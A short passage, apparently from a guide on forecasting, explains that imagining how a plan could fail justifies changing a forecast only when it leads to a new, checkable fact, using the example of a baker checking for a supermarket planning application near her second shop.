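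A failure story can justify changing her forecast if it leads her to a fact she didn't have. She could check whether a supermarket has applied for permission to build on the site. If it has, the 20% was probably too low, and she should lower her estimate of the second shop's chances. If there is no application and the site is unsuitable, she can stop investigating the supermarket and find out how old her oven is.
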